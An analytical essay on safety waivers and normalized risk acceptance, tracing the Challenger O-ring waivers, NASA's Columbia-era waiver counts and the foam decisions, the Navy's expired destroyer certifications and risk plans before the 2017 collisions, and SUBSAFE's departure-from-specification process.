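Counting only losses also ignores the burned O-rings, which are most of the evidence. All four flights with joints at 63°F or colder had O-ring damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer flights. The pattern isn't conclusive, since all four cold flights also came after Marshall had raised the leak-check pressure on field joints. But the managers who discussed the cold the night before the launch couldn't see the pattern, because they compared only the flights with damage and left out the undamaged ones, all of which had flown with joints at 66°F or above.

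### Near misses outside NASA

One accident can't show whether people in general relax after a lucky escape. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, business school researchers at Georgetown University, studied the question in the laboratory. They define a near miss as an event that had a real chance of ending badly but turned out well by luck. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they argued that managers learn little from near misses because they count them as successes and so feel safer. They distinguished this feeling from the calculated risk, which may not change after a lucky result.

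In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed two groups the same figures on past failures, and one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. This let them compare people who differed only in whether they knew about the near misses.

With Matthew Cronin, the pair later extended the work to an approaching hurricane and to an oil rig in the path of a storm. In *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, the security writer Schneier (2015) reprinted the main result, that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that hadn't happened underestimated the danger the next time and made riskier choices. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) also describes when a near miss leads people to take precautions instead.

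Mulloy showed both reactions at Marshall. The burned backup ring alarmed him enough that he imposed a constraint, but within weeks he was waiving it because the backup had held and he thought he knew why the first ring had not. The experiments make Vaughan's mechanism more plausible but test it only partly. Dillon and Tinsley worked on both papers, so the second is not an independent replication. The participants also made individual judgments, whereas Vaughan describes an organization in which each official decision became the starting point for the next. An experiment closer to her theory would have teams approve a risk, record their reasons and pass the file to another team.

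### What each renewal left out

Each of Mulloy's waivers covered a single flight and then expired, as safety specialists usually want. This limit gave little protection because renewal required only a judgment that recent damage resembled earlier damage, not new evidence that the joint was safe. Mulloy, who approved the waivers, was also the project manager responsible for having the boosters ready.

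Thiokol had better evidence from a test, run around the time of the constraint, of how well an O-ring followed the metal when a joint opened. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test. Thiokol sent Marshall these results in August 1985, and Mulloy waived the constraint for five more flights before Challenger's. If each waiver had needed to state the temperatures at which the evidence held, a launch at 31°F would have required a new argument. Thiokol's engineers would not have supplied one, because they were advising against any launch below 53°F.

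## Columbia: thousands of waivers, and the procedure NASA built afterwards

After Challenger, NASA reviewed every shuttle part whose failure could kill the crew and required a newly approved waiver for each one it kept. By early 2003, the shuttle program held more than 3,000 of these waivers. On 1 February, Columbia broke up over Texas 16 minutes before it was due to land, killing all seven people on board. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), a piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and broke open the front edge of the left wing. During re-entry, hot air entered through the hole and melted the wing's aluminum structure.

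Journalists soon connected the accident with the waivers. In March 2003 TIME reported that Columbia had accumulated many of them, and quoted a Board member who called them "a pretty deep stack" but added that many were legitimate. The waivers show a lot about how NASA accepted risk, but NASA appears never to have issued one for the foam, which complicates any claim that waivers caused the accident.

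### Why a shuttle part needed a waiver to fly

Engineers compiled the shuttle's Critical Items List by working out how each piece of hardware could fail and what the worst result would be. The most serious ratings were Criticality 1 and, for items with a backup, 1R, both of which Challenger's booster joints had held. Lower ratings covered failures that could at worst end the mission. According to the National Research Council, which audited the process for NASA in 1988, NASA's policy was not to fly with critical items, so the program needed a waiver for each one it kept.

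Some parts could not have met that policy. Harwood (2003) reported in *External tank experts recount two decades of debris shedding* that James Halsell, a senior shuttle commander, told the Columbia investigators NASA had known from the beginning that three systems could not be fail-safe. One of them was the heat shield, which had no backup. A waiver on this list might therefore record only that the crew would die if a sound part stopped working, and not that the part was defective or that somebody had cut corners.

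Each waiver was based on a "retention rationale", a written argument for keeping the part as it was. The National Research Council found that these rationales were biased toward proving the design safe, sometimes ignoring significant evidence against it. NASA had no consistent criteria for accepting or rejecting them, and the Council saw little effort to eliminate the dangerous failures through design changes. It also objected that NASA formally treated all Criticality 1 and 1R items alike, although some of these failures were far more likely than others. Senior managers who gave every item the same attention would have less for the worst ones.

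NASA also granted waivers on launch day. It had written criteria for deciding whether conditions were good enough to launch, and it waived an average of two per launch. The auditors proposed that nobody be able to waive most of these criteria. For the few that could still be waived, NASA would list in advance the circumstances that justified a waiver and the person who could grant it.

### How many waivers there were

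Fifteen years later, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted 5,396 entries on the list, 4,222 of them rated Criticality 1 or 1R. Of those, 3,233 had waivers. NASA had left more than 36% of those waivers, or at least 1,160, unreviewed for the previous ten years.

Halsell, however, told the investigators that NASA had studied its waivers in 2000 and found the process good, with an annual review of whether each waiver was still appropriate and necessary. Perhaps the review only confirmed that each waiver still applied to something, without reconsidering the reasons for granting it. If that doesn't explain the discrepancy, the Board's figure is more credible, because its staff had examined the files and Halsell was defending a process he had worked in.

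Kelly (2005), in *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*, recalled that his newspaper, Florida Today, had counted 1,672 waivers for accepted flaws in critical systems at the time of Columbia's launch, twice as many as when Challenger was lost. Shuttle officials later gave him a total of nearly 6,000.

| Waivers | Source | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,672 | Florida Today, cited by Kelly | Accepted flaws in systems whose failure could destroy the orbiter, at Columbia's launch |
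| 3,233 | Columbia Accident Investigation Board | Items rated Criticality 1 or 1R, 2003 |
| Nearly 6,000 | Shuttle officials, cited by Kelly | All engineering and safety requirements, before the clean-up |
| About 500 | Shuttle officials, cited by Kelly | The same, in June 2005 |

The largest figure is the easiest to explain, because it includes requirements of every kind. The gap between 1,672 and 3,233 is harder to explain, but Florida Today may have left out items with backups or counted only the waivers that applied to Columbia itself. The totals also depend on what was counted as one waiver. NASA's files contained duplicates, and one type of problem could produce hundreds of separate waivers, so two careful people could have counted the same files and reached totals that differed by a factor of two.

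Much of the doubling since Challenger probably came from NASA recording dangers that already existed, so the comparison is less alarming than it sounds. According to the National Research Council, the number of Criticality 1 and 1R items rose substantially after the 1986 accident because NASA changed its classification rules and re-examined the entire shuttle. Kelly noted that most of the waivers in force in 2003 dated from that overhaul.

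The Columbia Accident Investigation Board nevertheless treated the number of critical items and waivers as a measure of risk, which it said "has grown substantially". The count can't establish that, because it also depends on how hard an organization looks for dangerous parts. The old, unreviewed waivers are better evidence against NASA. A 1988 argument for keeping a part could draw only on tests and flights up to that year, and for more than a third of the waivers nobody had compared the argument with a decade of later experience.

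### What NASA called the foam

Foam kept the tank's liquid hydrogen and oxygen cold and stopped ice from forming on the outside. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reproduced two design requirements that should have kept the foam in place. The first prohibited the shuttle from shedding debris that would endanger the crew or vehicle, or delay preparations for the next flight. The second prohibited any debris from the tank's critical zone, apart from normal wear caused by heat. The heat shield's designers assumed that only tiny pieces would hit it. They had to make it withstand impacts of up to 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a paper clip dropped from waist height.

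Debris did so much damage on the first shuttle flight, in 1981, that NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. Debris also damaged the orbiter on every later flight, leaving an average of 143 gouges in the tiles each time. As shuttles kept landing safely, NASA's engineers and managers came to see foam strikes as damage to repair between flights.

They did this through official paperwork. When something went wrong on a flight, NASA could declare an In-Flight Anomaly, and a named part of the organization then had to resolve the problem before the next launch or prove that it was no threat. In 1983 a 19-by-12-inch piece of foam came off the left bipod ramp, a foam wedge near one of the struts that held the orbiter's nose to the tank. NASA declared an anomaly and closed it once workers had repaired the orbiter's tiles. The flight documents didn't mention correcting what made the foam come off.

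After another large piece of foam came off the same ramp in 1992, two offices closed the event for incompatible reasons. The office responsible for how the shuttle's parts worked together called the damage an accepted risk. NASA defined an accepted risk as a threat that it understood but could not completely eliminate, arising from circumstances unlikely to recur. The tank project said the foam was not a safety issue. Neither description was accurate, because foam came off on most flights and engineers still weren't sure why.

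NASA had already had a serious warning about debris in 1988, when material from a booster's nose cap, not foam, knocked a tile off Atlantis. The commander said the orbiter looked as if someone had "blasted" it with a shotgun. A thick aluminum plate happened to be under the missing tile and may have stopped hot gas from burning through. Mission Control had told the crew to inspect the damage with a camera, but in 2003 managers refused engineers' requests for pictures of Columbia in orbit.

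Foam came off the left bipod ramp again in October 2002, when a piece about a foot long hit one of Atlantis's boosters and left a gouge three inches deep. NASA's photo analysts recommended declaring an anomaly. The program's managers declined, although they had declared one for every earlier loss from the ramp that they knew about. Instead, they assigned the tank project an "action" to find the cause and propose a fix by 5 December. The next shuttle was due to launch on 10 November, so it could fly before the answer arrived. The deadline later slipped until after Columbia's planned return. The Board thought pressure to finish a section of the space station on time had influenced the managers' decision.

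At a readiness review on 31 October, the tank's project manager defended flying. He pointed out in his slides that foam had not dangerously damaged an orbiter in 112 flights. He also claimed, wrongly, that the ramp's design had not changed, and described the probability of losing foam as "no higher/no lower than previous flights". But that probability was already high. The Board later found that the left ramp had lost foam on seven of the 72 flights with usable pictures, or about 10%.

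NASA's headquarters safety office told the same meeting that there was a 99% chance that no foam would come off that area. It got this figure partly by including the right-hand ramp, which had never been seen to lose foam, and by starting the count after three known losses. Those at the meeting agreed to call foam an accepted risk, and the shuttle flew. The manager who chaired Columbia's mission team later called the argument "lousy" in an email. Columbia's own readiness review did not discuss the October loss. Program rules required such a discussion only for anomalies, and the loss had been classified as an action.

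### Whether the waivers were to blame

None of these decisions appears to have been a waiver. Seven members of the group that assessed NASA's preparations for flying again wrote in *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005) that the program decided only "after 113 flights", the last of which was Columbia's, that it needed to change or waive the no-debris requirement. Their account strongly suggests that no earlier waiver existed. The heat shield may have had a waiver because it lacked a backup, but that waiver would not have allowed the tank to shed foam onto it.

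The 3,233 waivers did not directly cause the accident, because the foam would have come off even if NASA had held none.

A more plausible charge is that the waivers hid danger. Kelly quoted the Shuttle Independent Assessment Team, which had investigated an engine malfunction on a 1999 Columbia launch and concluded that the number of waivers, and NASA's way of approving them, made the risks accepted for launch "invisible" to program managers. Investigators of the Columbia accident also found that only the most expert users could search the waiver database effectively. But managers knew about the foam, which they discussed at length three months before the accident and misjudged. The waivers may have contributed indirectly by taking up attention that the foam needed, though nobody has measured that.

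The waivers look most like a symptom of how NASA judged risk, because they rested on the same kind of argument as the foam decisions. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found many hazard reports that relied on words such as "believed" or accepted a risk because of experience on earlier flights. The 1988 auditors had criticized the waivers for much the same weakness.

A waiver might have helped, because someone would have had to quote the no-debris requirement and admit in writing that the tank didn't meet it. That would have made it harder to describe foam loss as routine maintenance. But Mulloy's six waivers before Challenger show how easily a manager can renew permission because the last flight survived. The result would have depended on who had to approve the waiver, which in 2002 was still the shuttle program.

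### The sum that single approvals miss

Suppose that a shuttle flies with 100 waivers, each of which adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing the vehicle on any flight. An official who sees one request at a time could reasonably approve every one of them. If the risks are independent, the chance of getting through a flight without any of them destroying the vehicle is 0.9999^100, or about 0.990. The chance of a loss is therefore

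1 − 0.9999^100 ≈ 0.00995,

or about 1%. Over 100 flights it rises to 1 − 0.9999^10,000, about 63%. Nobody in this example ever approved a risk of 1%, let alone 63%.

An increase of 1% is large compared with NASA's target for later spacecraft. In July 2003 guidelines described by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA expected a probability of safe return of around 0.9999 for a reusable craft making 100 or more flights to low Earth orbit. A single waiver from the example would use up the entire allowed risk of about 0.0001.

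The shuttle's real waivers must have carried an average risk below 1 in 10,000, because 3,233 waivers at that level would have destroyed the vehicle on 28% of flights, and NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights. Even if waived items had caused both losses, a rate of 1.8%, the average waiver would have added a risk of only about 1 in 180,000 per flight. Hardly any reviewer would refuse a risk that small, yet together the waivers would still have caused the loss of about one shuttle every 56 flights.

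If the waived parts tend to fail together, the chance that at least one fails goes down. Whether or not the failures are independent, that chance can never exceed the sum of the separate risks. However, the calculation leaves out combinations of two failures that are harmless separately but together destroy the vehicle. In 1988 the National Research Council warned that NASA concentrated on single failures and neglected these combinations. By 2001 the program no longer required Boeing, the contractor for this work, to analyze hazards across the whole shuttle.

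NASA couldn't have properly added up the risks of its waivers, because most of the waivers rested on written judgments without a probability attached. Crippen and colleagues repeated the Columbia investigators' warning that "little pieces of risk add up" until managers no longer know the total, and said that the problem persisted in 2005.

### From nearly 6,000 waivers to about 500

Before flying again, NASA spent two years reviewing every known violation of the shuttle's engineering and safety requirements. By June 2005 it had cut the number of waivers from nearly 6,000 to about 500, Kelly reported. Reviewers removed waivers for parts that no longer flew, systems NASA had since redesigned, and procedures that no longer applied to the shuttle's missions. They also removed duplicates.

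Wayne Hale, the program's deputy manager, said removing "the clutter and out-of-date paperwork" would keep managers' attention on real problems. NASA's return-to-flight plan added that managers could now tell which waivers involved real safety issues and which were merely administrative. Not all of the remaining 500 waivers concerned the most critical systems, but NASA did not yet have a separate figure for those that did.

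Kelly's article opens by stating that the shuttles would fly with 90% fewer known problems, which makes the clean-up sound like a larger gain in safety than it was. Deleting waivers for parts that no longer flew did not make any flight safer, though it did make the list short enough to read. The clean-up also makes the original total of 6,000 less damning, because if thousands of those waivers were obsolete or duplicates, NASA was accepting far fewer live departures than the total suggested.

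When Discovery launched in July 2005, a piece of foam came off a different part of the tank, the PAL ramp, and fell well clear of the orbiter. According to *NASA's PAL Ramp Foam Problem a Lesson in Failure, Shuttle Chief Says* (2005), Hale said that NASA had wrongly thought it understood how foam came loose. "We were lucky," he added. A well-kept list of waivers could not have corrected this misunderstanding of the physics.

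### Fewer waivers on paper

Years of criticism for having too many waivers had also given the program a reason to avoid calling anything a waiver. Crippen and colleagues wrote that it had become reluctant to add waivers and was choosing "to 'beat' the system by using other means". Their main example was the external tank. A design review in February 2005 left many items open, meaning the project had not finished showing that the tank met its requirements. The project put them all into a "Verification Limitations Document" and said this would remove the need for any waivers. The document recorded the deficiencies, but a count of waivers would have missed them.

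The program first added a limit to the no-debris requirement, under which foam from the tank could not strike with more than 1,500 foot-pounds of energy. Tests then showed that the wing's front panels could not reliably survive impacts that large, but NASA had already modified tanks to meet the limit. Someone next proposed a permanent waiver for the tank, which caused a dispute. The alternative was to write an "exception" into the requirement itself, which would make a waiver unnecessary. In June 2005, with the shuttle already on the launch pad, managers were still deciding how to document requirements and exceptions.

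People in the program could also disagree in good faith about whether to call a departure a waiver, a deviation or an exception. At the readiness review for the 2005 flight, NASA tried to settle its terms and found 11 definitions of "waiver" in its documents, seven of "deviation" and five of "exception". A low count in one category means little when staff can move the same departure into another.

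Some requirements never got far enough to need a waiver. Crippen and colleagues said that people often left requirements unwritten so that nobody could fail to meet them, and that when a task fell behind, the program sometimes declared it no longer mandatory. At one review, nobody in the room objected when a senior manager remarked that items didn't have to be certified to fly and that "we can even get waivers for the safety cert if need be".

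Seven members expressed these views in an annex to the group's report, written before the launch, and they acknowledged that many of the improvements to the shuttle were real. But their examples are specific, with dates and document titles. They suggest that pressing an organization to reduce its waivers, without checking what happens to the underlying departures from requirements, can push those departures into places where outsiders are less likely to look.

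### Taking the decision away from the program

The Columbia investigators wanted to change both the number of waivers and who granted them. Warwick reported that they recommended putting engineers from outside the shuttle program in charge of every technical requirement and every waiver. Stephen Turcotte, a member of the Board, said the program "should not be deciding its own margins".

The safety staff had little independence before the accident. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle program decided how much safety support to buy from NASA's centers, so the safety experts were funded by the managers they were supposed to check. One division chief at Johnson Space Center advised the program on safety and also ran a safety review for headquarters, so he was assessing his own work. Because the program's managers had to think about cost and schedule, the Board wanted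 people without those duties to own the requirements, as in the Navy's submarine program.

This went further than the National Research Council had gone after Challenger. Its auditors wanted an independent evaluation of each waiver, but insisted that line managers remain responsible for risk because only they could change the design, budget and schedule. The auditors reasonably worried that if a separate office held all the power to accept risk, program managers could come to see safety as that office's problem. The Columbia investigators had seen the opposite failure, in which managers held the power and their advisers could not stop them.

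NASA's later procedure divides the decision between the project and the technical authorities, the independent officials who sign waiver requests at the Armstrong center. NASA funds these officials separately from the projects they oversee.

When a decision leaves people at risk, NASA's 2021 requirements for managing space flight programs call for three agreements. The technical authority must agree, on technical merits, that the risk is acceptable. The people who will bear the risk, or someone who speaks for them, must consent to it. The program or project manager then formally accepts it. Line managers keep the responsibility that the 1988 auditors wanted them to have, but they can't accept the risk alone.

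Anyone who thinks the decision is wrong can file a formal dissent. The two sides set out the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons. The dispute then goes up through management, as far as the NASA administrator if necessary. A manager may continue the work in the meantime but must tell the next level of management.

Under these rules, the foam decision of October 2002 would have needed the agreement of an engineer outside the shuttle program and the consent of the astronauts. But the waiver procedure starts only when someone recognizes a departure from a requirement and asks for permission. In 2002 the program's managers classified the foam loss as an "action", and no one requested a waiver.

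## Navy destroyers in Japan: sailing on risk plans in place of certifications

The US Navy documented the gaps in the training of its warships in Japan, whereas NASA apparently never issued a waiver for the foam that destroyed Columbia. By 2017 nearly all of the Navy's Japan-based warships had let at least one required certification expire, and each had a written plan for sailing without it. That summer two of the destroyers collided with merchant ships. USS Fitzgerald and the container ship ACX Crystal collided off Japan on 17 June, and seven sailors died. USS John S. McCain and the tanker Alnic MC collided near Singapore on 21 August, and ten died.

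The U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017) is the main account of the plans. Admiral Phil Davidson, who led U.S. Fleet Forces Command, had 60 days and a team of 34 to examine both collisions and two less serious accidents from earlier that year. The team was investigating its own service, but it criticized decisions made by headquarters in all four cases.

### What a certification attested

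A certification recorded that a crew had passed a set of exercises in one area, such as navigation, seamanship or surface warfare. Trainers from the Afloat Training Group, which assessed crews for the surface fleet, first confirmed that the equipment worked, then taught and practiced the skills with the crew, and finally held a graded test. The seamanship exercises included recovering a person from the water and mooring to a buoy, and the navigation exercises included anchoring at a precise spot.

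Ships based in the United States followed a 36-month cycle of maintenance, training and then deployment. Ships in Japan renewed their certifications every 24 months, and the Navy treated them as ready for missions whenever they weren't in major maintenance, so crews had to train in whatever time was left. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticized this arrangement in 2015. *Navy Readiness* (Pendleton, 2017), by a GAO director, compared the planned schedules for cruisers and destroyers. Ships based in the United States had 26% of their time set aside for training, while those in Japan had none, an approach Navy personnel called "train on the margins".

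### The Risk Assessment Mitigation Plan

When a ship couldn't quickly renew an expired certification, it produced a Risk Assessment Mitigation Plan, or RAMP. In it, the commanding officer explained what was preventing certification and what risks the ship would run without it. The plan was also supposed to include measures to reduce those risks, such as extra supervision or borrowed personnel, and a schedule for completing the certification. The Navy meant such plans to be rare. The Maritime Executive's *US Navy releases fleetwide readiness review* calls them "training waivers".

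A RAMP was meant to include most of what a good waiver request needs, but in practice it contained little about risk. According to the U.S. Navy, almost all the plans for ships based in Yokosuka, the main base, gave insufficient training time as the cause and rescheduled training as the remedy. A new training date isn't a compensating measure, because it doesn't protect the crew on voyages before that date. The new dates were also unreliable, since the fleet canceled 84 training events for Japan-based ships because of operational demands. When it canceled the training a plan relied on, the plan usually included no other protection for the crew.

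Suppose a destroyer's surface warfare certification expires in March and the ship has no free week until June. The usual plan would report the shortage of time and give the June date. A plan that dealt with the risk would identify what the crew could no longer do reliably, perhaps tracking many ships at once in the dark. It could require the captain to be on the bridge in heavy traffic, or route the ship around busy lanes until June. Such a plan would make the ship slower or less useful for three months, so a captain under pressure to keep the ship available would have a reason not to write it.

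The local destroyer squadron, fleet trainers and commanders in the United States could all use the system to keep ships on patrol, according to Military Times' *US Navy worked around its own standards to keep ships underway* (2017). The commander of the Seventh Fleet, which runs naval operations in the western Pacific, had authority over the decision to send an uncertified ship on a mission. Davidson's team found that nobody in Japan had separated the job of producing trained ships from that of using them. Whoever accepted the risk therefore also needed the ship, much as the manager who renewed the Challenger waivers was responsible for having the boosters ready.

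### How many certifications had expired

According to Pendleton, 37% of the warfare certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews in Japan had expired by June 2017, up from 7% in January 2015. The GAO had used the earlier figure in its May 2015 report. Eight of the 11 ships had no current certification in seamanship. More than two-thirds of the expired certifications had been out of date for at least five months.

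Published accounts of these figures seem to conflict. Military Times wrote that nearly 40% of the ships were operating without valid certifications, while Davidson's team found that nearly 100% of Japan-based ships had at least one expired certification. The GAO counted certifications, not ships. Each ship needed many, so a little over a third of all certifications could lapse and still leave almost no ship fully certified. The Navy's own count of certifications is close to the GAO's, although it covers Japan-based surface forces in general, not only cruisers and destroyers.

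| Date | Who counted | Published figure | Share not current |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | U.S. Navy | 93% completed | 7% |
| January 2015 | Pendleton | 7% expired | 7% |
| 2016 | U.S. Navy | 62% completed | 38% |
| June 2017 | Pendleton | 37% expired | 37% |

There is similar confusion about the two destroyers. Fitzgerald and McCain both held current certifications in navigation, which the Navy tests separately from seamanship, but neither held one in surface warfare. It would therefore be accurate to call either ship certified or uncertified, depending on the area.

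A rough calculation shows how far the system had moved from its purpose. If a certification lasts 24 months and renewing it takes another *d* months after it expires, the long-run share of expired certifications is *d*/(24 + *d*). A share of 7% implies a delay of just under two months, which a temporary plan could reasonably cover, while a share of 37% implies a delay of about 14 months. Because the share was still changing, 14 months isn't an estimate of the true average, but a ship that late has gone more than half of another cycle without the certification.

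Crews fell behind because ships were spending more time on missions and in the shipyard. The Seventh Fleet's cruisers and destroyers averaged 116 days at sea in 2015 and 162 in 2016. At the Yokosuka repair yard, the workload had grown by more than 15% since 2012 but capacity by only 10%, so maintenance ran late and took up time meant for training. The fleet's headquarters also stopped holding scheduling conferences after November 2016. Requests for ships came from several sources, and the U.S. Navy said "every task was a priority".

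### Whether anyone refused a plan

Davidson's team found that every Japan-based ship with an expired certification had a RAMP in place. Refusals were therefore probably rare, although the totals can't rule them out. Headquarters could have sent some plans back for changes, or kept a ship in port for a few weeks until it recertified. The team concluded that the process had become an "administrative acknowledgement" of expired certifications, without a true evaluation of the risk.

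The design of the procedure may have contributed. Unlike an Air Force waiver request, which calls for a decision, a RAMP was more like a notice. The captain informed headquarters of the risk, and headquarters was then supposed to make an informed decision about using the ship. If headquarters only filed the plan, the ship stayed on the schedule.

Captains couldn't easily hold their own ships back either. Sailors, particularly on ships based in Japan, told Davidson's team they believed their commanding officer couldn't say "no", whatever the consequences for the ship.

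The plans were more honest than the invented training records that Army officers described, because anyone who read one would learn that the training hadn't happened. But senior leaders don't seem to have combined the information in them. Several retired senior Navy officials told Military Times that they hadn't known the program existed, although the Seventh Fleet had used it increasingly over the previous two years. The extent of its use alarmed Navy officials when they examined it. Admiral Bill Moran, the Navy's second most senior officer, told the House Armed Services Committee that he had long made favorable assumptions about how proficient the force in Japan was. Federal News Network summarized his testimony as an admission that the Navy had been too optimistic about how safely those ships could operate at the pace they were keeping.

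In 2012 the GAO recommended a comprehensive assessment of the risks in the Navy's plan for keeping surface ships ready, including the risk from a high pace of operations. According to an appendix to the U.S. Navy review, the Department of Defense rejected the recommendation, saying that such an assessment was "neither necessary nor desirable" because existing processes were sufficient.

### Whether the lapses caused the collisions

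An expired certification on a ship that has collided is weak evidence of a cause when nearly every ship in the same fleet has one. The timing is also inconclusive, because surface ship accidents had been falling slowly before 2017, while certifications in Japan were lapsing. Senior leaders were even told in a 2013 safety briefing that missed training had "no apparent correlation" with the accident rate, but Davidson's team reexamined the data and found that this conclusion rested on elementary analytical mistakes. The details of the two collisions are more informative.

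Fitzgerald was crossing a busy shipping lane at night, at relatively high speed. The officers on the bridge failed to tell two nearby ships apart and didn't calculate how close the traffic would pass. The team in the combat information center, where sailors combine radar and other reports, was unaware of several ships nearby. Nobody called the captain, although his standing orders required it. The watch was also tired, because the whole crew had reported by 6 a.m. for a full day's work and the collision happened at 1:30 the next morning.

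Trainers had assessed Fitzgerald's navigation only four months earlier. Their notes on most of the individual exercises mention poor communication between the bridge and other stations, and some record trouble fixing the ship's position promptly and accurately. The summary comments included none of this, and the ship received its certification. The navigation exercises also didn't cover tracking and avoiding other ships, the task at which the crew failed in June, so the certification was misleading even though it was valid.

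McCain's crew lost control of a ship that was working properly. The helmsman was struggling to control both steering and speed, so the captain ordered the crew to split the two jobs between two consoles. They transferred the steering by mistake while doing this, and uncoupled the controls for the left and right propeller shafts. The helmsman reported that the steering had failed. The captain ordered the ship to slow down, but the sailor at the second console slowed only the left shaft, and the ship turned harder to the left, into the tanker's path.

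Three sailors on McCain's bridge were on loan from the cruiser Antietam, which was under repair. They had not received adequate training on the differences between the ships, and two had qualification dates matching the day they came aboard. A RAMP could include borrowed personnel as a safeguard, but on McCain they added to the danger.

Renewing McCain's certifications probably wouldn't have exposed the problem. According to the U.S. Navy, crews had no rigorous training for a real or apparent loss of steering, and the bridge simulators couldn't reproduce one. The captain had also rejected advice to call up a larger team at 5 a.m. for the approach to the Singapore Strait. He wanted the crew to rest until 6, and the ships collided at about 5:24.

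Of the lapsed certifications, surface warfare is the most likely to have mattered. Its more advanced exercises required the bridge and the combat information center to cooperate. On all four ships in the 2017 accidents, this certification had expired nine to 17 months earlier. Fitzgerald's crew might have shared information better if it had recently passed those exercises. However, one of the four ships, the cruiser Lake Champlain, was based in San Diego, so the weakness wasn't confined to ships on the Japanese schedule.

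The expired certifications were mostly a symptom of too little training time, which also left crews short of practice. Military Times made a similar judgment at the time, writing that nobody could directly link poor readiness to the accidents.

The plans are a more plausible cause. They made it appear that ships were always available, and headquarters relied on the plans when assigning missions. Headquarters generally didn't ask for extra ships from elsewhere, even as the data showed readiness declining. If headquarters had kept ships with long-expired certifications in port to train, Fitzgerald and McCain might not have been at sea on those nights. Keeping them in port would not have been enough by itself, because the crews could have passed the same narrow tests and then sailed into the same kind of traffic.

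### Moving approval up and finding time to train

By early September 2017, Admiral Scott Swift, commander of the Pacific Fleet, was directly supervising the RAMP system. Davidson's team recommended canceling every existing plan until inspectors had assessed all the Japan-based ships. It also asked the Pacific Fleet to consider whether the plans helped manage risk. The inspectors checked basic skills and areas such as navigation, steering and damage control. Naval Today's *Seven forward-deployed US Navy ships pass readiness tests so far* reported the first results.

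A more senior approver can see all the requests together and has more power to turn down a mission or ask for ships from elsewhere. But the Pacific Fleet's commander also has missions to carry out, so moving the decision up to him made it more visible without making it independent. Davidson's team therefore wanted a separate organization, Naval Surface Group Western Pacific, to maintain, train and certify the ships in Japan while the Seventh Fleet used them.

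The Navy Secretary's office released a second study, the Strategic Readiness Review, in December. Defense News' *New SECNAV report criticizes Navy culture and top brass decisions* (2017) reported that the review questioned the plan for a new command. The Maritime Executive's *US Navy releases high level readiness review* reported that the review also described a "normalization-of-deviation", a term close to Vaughan's, and called for independent checks to guard against it.

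The study's hardest recommendation was to accept fewer missions. Defense Daily's *Navy strategic review calls better readiness standards less bureaucratic overlap* quotes its view that, at the current level of funding, leaders "must accept less Navy presence worldwide". Without fewer missions, a stricter approving authority could refuse a plan only by leaving a mission undone, so higher-ranking officers would face the same pressure to approve plans that lower-ranking officers had faced before.

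The Department of Defense had already promised dedicated training time in 2015, when it accepted the GAO's recommendation for a sustainable schedule. It reported that it had drawn up new schedules for all ships based overseas. But when Pendleton and his colleagues asked again in August 2017, Pacific Fleet officials said the schedules for cruisers and destroyers in Japan were still under review and not in use. Yet an appendix to the U.S. Navy review states that commanders had "developed and implemented" a sustainable schedule for all overseas ships in 2014. The main text of the same review concludes that ships at Yokosuka could no longer carry out the intended schedule, a problem that an auditor would have missed by checking only whether a schedule existed.

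By 2019 a Navy oversight committee had combined 117 recommendations from the two reviews and several other reports. The U.S. Navy's *Navy Readiness Reform Oversight Committee One Year Later* (2019) reported progress but described the committee's work as "far from complete". The Navy was again assessing itself, and carrying out a recommendation doesn't prove that crews handle their ships better. Stronger evidence would be the number of requests the new approving authority had refused and the results of unannounced tests in heavy traffic.

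## The Navy's submarine safety program: few departures, closely tracked

The Navy is much stricter with its submarines than it was with the destroyers in Japan, which it let sail on expired certifications. It can forbid a submarine to dive if the boat has missed certain safety inspections, unless headquarters approves a waiver. The rule is part of SUBSAFE, a program the Navy created in June 1963, two months after USS Thresher sank on a test dive, killing all 129 people aboard.

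SUBSAFE is meant to keep seawater out of a submarine and to make sure the submarine can recover if water gets in. Its requirements cover the pressure hull, every system that contains seawater or is exposed to it, and the equipment a crew would need to surface after flooding. Weapons and the reactor have their own safety programs, and SUBSAFE wasn't designed to prevent accidents such as the 1988 fire aboard the submarine USS Bonefish.

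The program has this narrow scope because it began in response to one kind of accident, but the narrow scope also makes strict rules practical. The Navy marks the SUBSAFE boundary on each boat's drawings and generally prescribes both the result and the method for everything inside it. Builders have more freedom with ordinary equipment outside the boundary.

NASA (2002) sent a team to Navy offices and shipyards and described the program in detail six weeks before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The Navy hosted the visits and checked the text for accuracy. The team had watched auditors examine a shipyard's procedures but not yet certify a submarine. Its report is therefore good evidence of what the rules require but weaker evidence of how well people follow them.

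### How a departure is requested, approved and closed

A "departure from specification" is the Navy's term for a failure to meet a drawing, procedure or other binding document. A crew that won't correct the problem before the boat sails must request approval, whether it caused the problem during a repair or found it already there.

Suppose a repair crew replaces a seawater pipe the day before the boat is due to sail, but a faulty pump means the crew can test the pipe only below the required pressure. The crew has to grade this departure from specification, which is major if it affects anyone's safety, the ship's control systems or its watertightness. This one is major because a weak seawater pipe could let water in. On the *Departure from Specification Request*, the crew also marks whether the departure involves SUBSAFE. The form comes from the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which oversees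 the design, construction and maintenance of Navy ships.

| Request | Who can approve it |
|---|---|
| Minor departure | A local organization such as a shipyard, within limits that NAVSEA has set in writing |
| Major departure from a SUBSAFE requirement on a boat in service | NAVSEA |
| Diving with an overdue safety inspection | NAVSEA, by waiver |
| Waiver of a SUBSAFE technical requirement on a new boat | NAVSEA's engineering directorate and its submarine safety office, which must both agree |

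NAVSEA's engineers could refuse the request, which would keep the boat in port until the crew repeated the test. They could also approve it but limit the boat's depth or speed, or require the crew to fix the pipe when the boat returned. Unlike the new training dates in the destroyers' plans, a depth limit protects the crew during the voyage.

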